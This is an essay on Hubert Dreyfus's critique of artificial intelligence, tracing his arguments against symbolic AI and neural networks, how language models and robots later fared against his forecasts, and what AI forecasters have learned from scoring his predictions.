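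Some researchers came to agree with Dreyfus. Winograd lost faith in AI and began teaching Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford. At MIT, Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote game-playing programs that responded directly to the current scene and kept no internal model of the world, an idea they took partly from Heidegger. Dreyfus welcomed this work but noted that the programmers still decided in advance which features could matter. The historian Daniel Crevier later wrote that time had proven "the accuracy and perceptiveness of some of Dreyfus's comments" (quoted in *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*).

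Douglas Lenat agreed that AI had stalled for lack of common sense, but he concluded that the solution was to write it down, and in 1984 he set out to do so. His project, Cyc, was to contain the millions of facts that encyclopedias omit because every reader knows them, such as that when President Bush is in Washington, his left foot is there too. Lenat illustrated the need for this knowledge with the sentences "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Readers take "it" to mean the dog, but if Mary smashed it, they take "it" to mean the window. Lenat gave the project a 60 percent chance of success, and he wanted Cyc eventually to learn by reading books and articles for itself.

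Dreyfus's best objection was that a program takes longer to find the facts it needs as it stores more of them, whereas people find relevant information more easily the more they know about a subject. Lenat planned to add knowledge about which facts to look at, but Dreyfus replied that this would only give the program more facts to search. He thought it highly likely that the whole approach would be over by the end of the century.

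Cyc never reached Lenat's goal, even though he understood the difficulty and the project ran for four decades. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project gives its size as about 30 million statements, after some 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. Companies found specialised uses for it, but it never learned to educate itself by reading. Dreyfus had explained early on why Cyc would struggle, though one project's failure can't show that no hand-written system could ever work.

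### What he allowed neural networks

By the 1980s, Dreyfus was often challenged to explain how the mind works if not by rules and symbols. He and his brother Stuart first suggested that the brain might store holograms of past situations, an idea he later admitted was "somewhat vague and implausible". Neural networks then became popular again and offered another possible answer, because they could learn from examples without anyone specifying what the examples had in common.

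In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that symbolic AI was failing because it wrongly assumed that every area of life has a theory behind it. Neural networks did not depend on that assumption, but the brothers wrote that the networks might simply be getting "a deserved chance to fail".

Their main doubt was about generalisation. A network has to treat a new case like earlier ones of the same type, but any set of examples fits many different types. In 1992 Dreyfus illustrated this with a story about an army project in which a network learned to tell photographs of a forest with tanks from photographs without them, then failed on a new batch. In the first batch, the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

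Nobody has traced the tank story to an experiment, but the problem it describes does occur. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues tested networks they had trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did worse on images from hospitals outside their training data. A network could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from, which helps in guessing whether a patient has pneumonia because some hospitals see much more of it than others.

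Dreyfus argued that if designers restricted what a network could learn, the intelligence would be theirs and would not carry over to other contexts. If they left it unrestricted, he thought, it might generalise in ways people find senseless. He and Stuart suggested that a network might need the size and structure of a human brain, along with human needs, desires and emotions, and "a humanlike body".

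Dreyfus was more hopeful about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, without a teacher supplying the right answers. A backgammon program had reached the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. But he wrote that even with this method, no one had any idea how to make a machine generalise to new situations as people do.

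Dreyfus made his most testable statement on the subject in a 1997 debate with Dennett on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer. Dennett was helping to build Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT, and challenged Dreyfus to name something it would never do. Dreyfus answered that if Cog ran on symbolic rules, "it won't be able to understand natural language". He added that he saw no reason why a computer that simulated the brain's neurons would not be intelligent. He agreed with Dennett that performance is what counts, as long as it is in the everyday world and not in a closed one like chess.

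Ten years later, in his paper on why Heideggerian AI had failed, Dreyfus reported that Cog was in a museum, having achieved none of its goals. He now thought that even with a good model of the brain, a machine would also need a model of a body very much like ours, with our desires, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. Otherwise, nothing would matter to it in the way it matters to us.

### The pen again

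Today's language models are large neural networks trained on text, initially to predict what comes next. Programmers don't enter facts such as the size of a playpen by hand. A model turns each word into a long list of numbers, then revises these lists in dozens of steps, each time using the other words in the passage. The numbers for "pen" therefore end up different in a story about a toddler's toys than in one about a spy.

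A language model avoids the circle between words and context that Dreyfus described in 1965. It doesn't have to settle either one first, because it starts with rough values for all the words and adjusts them together.

Training on human writing also softens Dreyfus's dilemma about generalisation. Human writing is a vast record of how people generalise, and a network can't predict it well without picking up many of the same habits. Companies then train the models further on people's examples and ratings, so Dreyfus could still have said that people supply part of the intelligence. Unlike Lenat's staff, though, they don't supply it fact by fact.

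Language models translate well without a separate program for translation, and they can now handle Bar-Hillel's sentence. Their success with that sentence is weak evidence by itself, because it is famous and their training data probably included discussions of it. The Winograd Schema Challenge, named after SHRDLU's author, is a broader test. It uses pairs of sentences, much like Lenat's about Mary, in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. Vid Kocijan and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023) that systems built on language models had passed 90 percent by 2019. They doubt that this amounts to common sense, since the systems may have exploited patterns in the wording.

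*Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), a newer test by Kelly and colleagues at Google, contains 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, the average fell to 86 percent. This drop gives some support to Dreyfus's doubts about generalisation, because a person with common sense would not be expected to fail a question when it is reworded. Still, an average of 86 percent under such a strict rule suggests that the problem is far from "totally intractable".

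Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. This fits Dreyfus's view that perception would be harder to automate than abstract thought. But the models may be losing detail when they convert an image into numbers, so the result doesn't show that they fail for lack of a body.

### Understanding without a body

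One can accept all these results and still deny that language models understand what they write. On this view, the models' competence comes from the writing of people who have bodies. Those people wrote about thirst and bruises because they had felt them, and a model reproduces the patterns in their writing without having anything at stake.

Defenders of Cyc pointed to Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and couldn't use her hands to read braille, but had acquired common sense from books that other people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings, and a body with an inside and an outside that moved around in the world. The sociologist Harry Collins was not satisfied, and has argued that someone like Madeleine mainly needs to be embedded in a community's talk, with only a minimal body of her own. In *Embedded or embodied* (Collins 1996),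 a review of the 1992 edition of Dreyfus's book, he accepted its arguments and predictions but found three basic faults in it.

Language models are a more extreme test of Collins's idea than any he could have run in 1996, because they have language but no body. Their success counts heavily against the claim that using language well requires a body. Whether anything matters to them is a separate question, and it is hard to use it to defend Dreyfus's forecast because he agreed that performance is what counts. He also never made clear how closely a machine's body would have to resemble a human one.

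### Ping-pong

Dreyfus's doubts about bodily skill led to a simpler test, whether a computer-controlled arm could play ping-pong. According to Papert, Dreyfus argued in the *Review of Metaphysics* in September 1967 that such an arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough. Papert was hostile to Dreyfus, but Dreyfus's 1972 book makes a similar claim. Dreyfus wrote there that a computer would have to finish all its calculations before the ball arrived, so "the outlook is not very promising" (p. 163). He explained that an arm may have to change position a great deal to move between two points that are close together in space, as when someone scratches an ear and then the middle of the back. He also repeated a rumour that no program had yet moved the elaborate arm Minsky had built by 1965.

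Papert answered that whether a robot arm can intercept a ball is a routine engineering question, and engineers later showed that it can. By 1988 Russell Andersson of Bell Laboratories had built a robot that played ping-pong by calculating the ball's path and its own stroke in real time, the method Dreyfus had thought too slow. In 2024, a team at Google DeepMind tested a robot arm that had learned its strokes largely by trial and error in simulation. It played 29 people it had never faced and won 13 of the matches. It beat all the beginners and just over half of the intermediate players, and lost to all the advanced ones.

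The newer robot is closer to Dreyfus's account of skill. He thought people build a skill by stumbling on a movement that works and then following the principle "Do that again" (p. 165). He did not expect a digital computer to be able to learn this way.

### Right about rules, wrong about computers?

Dreyfus's defenders can say that AI succeeded by doing what he recommended. He argued that nobody could write common sense down as facts and rules when the leaders of the field were planning to do just that. The systems that finally learned to use language have no such list. They learn from examples, interpret words by their context, and recognise similarities that nobody has defined for them. Dreyfus had distinguished these approaches long before language models could hold a conversation. He wrote in 1972 that simulating a neural net on a computer was different from running a heuristic program,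 and he told Dennett much the same in 1997.

His critics can answer that he called his book *What Computers Can't Do*, and his early argument was indeed about computers, not just about rules. A digital computer, he wrote, "must apply specific rules to determinate data" (p. 209), and he thought this would keep it from ever using language as people do. A language model applies exact rules of arithmetic to exact numbers, and it still uses language. Anyone who had taken his advice in 1972 would have stopped trying to get digital computers to do this. When neural networks returned, he wrote in 1992 that they too were probably on their way to failure.

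The critics have the stronger case about Dreyfus's forecasts. His defenders are right that he found a real flaw in symbolic AI, and Cyc supports them. But he mistook a limit on what programmers can write down for a limit on what digital computers can do. He should have recognized the difference from his own remark about simulated neural nets.

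## Lessons forecasters have drawn from his record

AI forecasters have used Dreyfus as a test case because he contradicted the leading experts of his day and enough time has passed to see who was right. Robert Miles, a science communicator who focuses on AI safety, released a video on the subject, "Predicting AI: RIP Prof. Hubert Dreyfus", after Dreyfus died in 2017. The fullest assessment is a paper by three researchers on how far to trust predictions about AI.

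### The 2014 assessment

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five cases, including Dreyfus's 1965 paper and the proposal for the Dartmouth conference. They define a prediction as any statement about future AI that evidence could refute, and sort predictions into timelines, scenarios, plans, and "issues and metastatements", which are claims about the obstacles facing an approach or about the field as a whole. They put Dreyfus in the last group. In their view, he relied on philosophical argument, his own judgement as a non-expert, and the outside view, which means forecasting a case from the record of similar cases.

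"The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions" calls Dreyfus an intelligent outsider because it finds nothing in his background to suggest expertise in AI or theories of mind. It argues that an outsider deserves no benefit of the doubt where an argument has a gap. To set reputation aside, it suggests imagining that someone else made the prediction, such as Warren Buffett or the Archbishop of Canterbury, and asking whether it would be as convincing. The label fits Dreyfus's knowledge of computers better than his knowledge of the mind, since he had written his doctoral thesis on the philosopher Edmund Husserl's theory of perception.

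Armstrong and colleagues credit Dreyfus with predicting that the optimism of 1965 would fade, that decent chess programs were still a long way off, and that computers would struggle with ambiguity. They call his predictions "astoundingly prescient" and say he was often "right for the right reasons". They give him too much credit for chess, since Mac Hack reached the level of an average tournament player within three years. They also treat his distrust of heuristics as a minor slip, although his forecast for chess and go depended on it.

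They write that his main fault was pushing his predictions to extremes. They cite his remark that "the boundary may be near" and his conclusion that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines, which in the long run would have to be non-digital. By the time they wrote, digital computers could beat anyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* They quote his conclusion without his short-run advice to pair people with computers, which makes him sound more defeatist than he was, but they also quote the milder of his two sentences about the boundary.

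Dreyfus later said that he had never claimed AI's achievements were impossible. Armstrong and colleagues disregard this, because people who know how things turned out tend to remember their own forecasts as better than they were. They instead judge him by his 1965 wording, which they read as strongly suggesting a limit to AI's progress. Relying on the original wording is sound, and it also helps Dreyfus, because he is not held to the "never" about chess that other people attributed to him.

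Forecasters have drawn two lessons from Dreyfus's record. The first is that the computer scientists of 1965 should have been less certain. They should at least have accepted that some of his analysis might be correct, and watched whether the cycle of success, excitement and stalling continued. The second is that philosophers can contribute useful ideas to AI.

### One famous outsider

Dreyfus was included in the study because his prediction was famous, so his case can't show how often outsiders are right. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, had published a book against AI in 1961. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, gave up on the book after four chapters. Taube's main argument was that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, rules out machine intelligence. He never seemed to explain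 why it wouldn't also rule out human intelligence. But Taube also held that translation needs an intuition that computers lack, and machine translation did stall. So an outsider with much weaker arguments could have predicted the near future about as well as Dreyfus did.

Muehlhauser had expected little from a philosopher steeped in Heidegger, but after reading the 1965 paper he judged its criticisms largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". He guessed that he would have found it compelling at the time, though he admitted that he could never read it without knowing what came next. He also took "digital computer" in the paper to mean a computer programmed by symbolic methods. Much of the forecast would hold up under that reading, but the reading is hard to reconcile with Dreyfus's remedy, which was to build a new kind of machine rather than write a new kind of program for the existing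 one.

The experts of the time disagreed among themselves. Muehlhauser quotes a 1961 panel at which Minsky bet that an existing IBM computer, properly programmed, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had said he was no expert on computers, answered, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Shannon, as much an insider as anyone, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. A funder could have developed moderate doubts by listening to Shannon, without deciding whether to trust a philosopher like Dreyfus.

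Being an expert seems to have made little difference to predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and colleagues analysed 95 published predictions and, leaving out dates after 2100, found a standard deviation of 26 years for the experts' dates and 27 for the non-experts'.

A harsher objection came up when Armstrong posted the case study on the forum LessWrong as *AI prediction case study 2*. A commenter complained that Dreyfus was a stopped clock because he always said no. He was also compared in the discussion to a program that sorts items into two classes when 75 percent of them belong to class A. If it answers "A" every time, it scores 75 percent without having learned anything. Similarly, anyone who had said no to all four of Simon's 1957 forecasts would have been right about at least three of them in 1967, without any theory of the mind. A defender replied that Dreyfus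 had also given the correct reasons. That is fair for symbolic AI, but it means that he deserves more credit for his explanation than for his forecast.

This also limits the lesson about philosophers. Dreyfus found a fault in symbolic AI, but it was mostly psychologists and computer scientists who developed the neural networks that eventually avoided it.

The 2014 scoring is also dated. Armstrong and colleagues submitted their paper in March 2013, three years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. They wrote that nobody had yet completed the tasks on the Dartmouth list, such as getting machines to use language and to solve problems then reserved for people. They thought the Dartmouth plan should, by all reasonable measures, have proved more reliable than Dreyfus, but the reverse had happened. In 2026 that contrast looks much weaker. The Dartmouth organisers expected far too much from one summer,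 but they were right that digital computers could do these things. The paper's example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict was the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026.

### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus based his forecast on a pattern in which AI projects began well and then stalled. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an influential collection of AI papers in 1963, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, a man climbing a tree was making progress towards the moon (p. 17). Feigenbaum and Feldman had also written that nobody had produced evidence of an obstacle AI could not overcome. Dreyfus rewrote their passage as a fifteenth-century alchemist's case for the philosopher's stone (pp. 85–86).

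Dreyfus later called this kind of optimism the "first-step fallacy", a term he credited to Bar-Hillel. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he explained that limited early success is no basis for predicting that a project will eventually succeed, just as climbing a hill is no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on.

This is logically correct, but it only removes one argument for optimism and doesn't show that the project will fail. In 1965 Dreyfus made the opposite mistake, treating a few years of slow progress as a sign that the limit was close. In the 2012 article he wrote that there was no reason to think AI "is even possible". That autumn a neural network from the University of Toronto won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the boom that led to today's language models. Image recognition is a kind of pattern recognition, the field Dreyfus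 had considered most important in 1965.

Several slowdowns did fit the pattern Dreyfus had described. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. Dreyfus had already written about that stall, so it hardly counts as a forecast. In the early 1970s the American defence research agency DARPA and the British government both cut their support for AI. Expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists supplied, helped turn AI into an industry worth billions of dollars by 1988, but the boom collapsed soon afterwards.

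These episodes differ more than they seem to. Muehlhauser found that the excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs, and that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. So someone arguing in 2010, for example, that experts always promise human-level AI and always fail had only one clear episode as evidence.

An outside view also depends on which cases count as similar. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the Dartmouth organisers were implicitly taking an outside view too. They had often solved hard problems by building simple models and refining them, and intelligence looked like another such problem. Dreyfus compared AI projects with one another. Someone who looked at hardware instead might have noticed Gordon Moore's April 1965 article, which reported that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every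 year.

Nearly all of Dreyfus's cases used the same method and the same generation of slow machines. A list of past stalls can't show when their cause will disappear. To predict that, a forecaster has to know the cause. Dreyfus had an explanation, that programmers could not write down everything people know, but he didn't use it to predict when progress might resume. If he was right about the cause, a forecaster could expect a change once machines began to learn what nobody had written down. Dreyfus, however, had ruled out learning as a way around the problem.

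Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) applied the first-step fallacy to Deep Blue, IBM's *Jeopardy!* program Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, each of which enthusiasts had called a step towards something more general. The warning fit Deep Blue and Watson, since today's leading systems owe little to either. It fit GPT-3 less well, because developers enlarged and refined the same kind of model until it could hold long conversations and help write proofs. Readers in 2021 could not have used the fallacy to tell GPT-3 apart from the other two.

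### How the verdict changed

| Scored in | Recent evidence | Verdict on Dreyfus |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack beats him at chess | Too pessimistic about chess |
| Late 1980s | The expert-systems boom fades | Right about symbolic AI |
| 1997 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov | Wrong about chess, still ahead on language |
| 2014 | Computers play chess superbly but translate roughly | Mostly right, but overconfident |
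| 2026 | Language models converse, translate and prove theorems | Right about hand-written rules, wrong about digital computers |

In 2007 Dreyfus said of the contest, "I figure I won and it's over", according to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*. *What AI Still Can't Do* (2021), a conference talk abstract, counted Simon's chess forecast as met in 1997 and the other three as "nowhere near". In the course slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) judged that neural networks outperformed people in every field Dreyfus had called stalled except problem solving. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have since weakened that exception.

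His firmest claims had no end date, so how they scored depended especially on when they were judged. Because one counterexample could refute them however long they had held up, every favourable score was provisional.

### Stating a forecast so that it can fail

The most useful lesson is to keep claims about a method separate from claims about a machine. "Nobody will manage to write common sense down as rules" and "no digital computer will have common sense" sounded much the same in 1965, when most of the field worked with hand-written rules. Dreyfus had good evidence only for the first. The Dartmouth organisers had also linked the two claims, conjecturing that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Dreyfus denied that anyone could produce such a description and concluded that the machines would fail, but engineers later got machines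 to use language without one.

A forecast also needs dates and quantities. Nobody can measure "near" or "a small extent", which is why Papert complained about the missing numbers. A date range can also be too wide to help. In 1977 a reporter quoted John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organisers, as expecting the necessary breakthroughs to take five to 500 years. The forecasts in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists were easier to check. Of those surveyed, 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years and 42 percent later still. By 1992 the first group could see that they had been wrong. Dreyfus could have predicted that by 1985 no program built on hand-written rules would translate an ordinary newspaper article well enough to print unedited. He would have been right, and his readers would have known that the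 prediction applied only until 1985.

It also helps to decide in advance what would prove a forecast wrong. Dreyfus cited weak chess programs as evidence that AI was near its limit, but he hadn't said how strong a program would have to be to change his mind. Mac Hack didn't change it, and when Deep Blue won, he and Dennett argued about what standard applied, since nobody had set one.

Someone other than the forecaster should score the predictions. The futurist Ray Kurzweil commissioned reviews of his own predictions, and one count rated 102 of 108 correct. But when nine volunteers recruited for a 2014 assessment checked the predictions he had made in 1999 for 2009, they rated 42 percent true or weakly true.

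Some recent writers on language models cite Dreyfus, though more for his philosophy than for his forecasts. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) uses him on the limits of rule-based systems. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) grants that deep learning escapes the problem he described, but objects that a neural network calculates which words are relevant to one another without caring about any of them. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) uses his arguments against neural networks as well as symbolic AI, and argues that the way language models are built makes them produce falsehoods, because they have no lived world to ground their words. This last argument comes closest to a forecast, but it would need to specify a test, an error rate and a year in which the models should still be failing.
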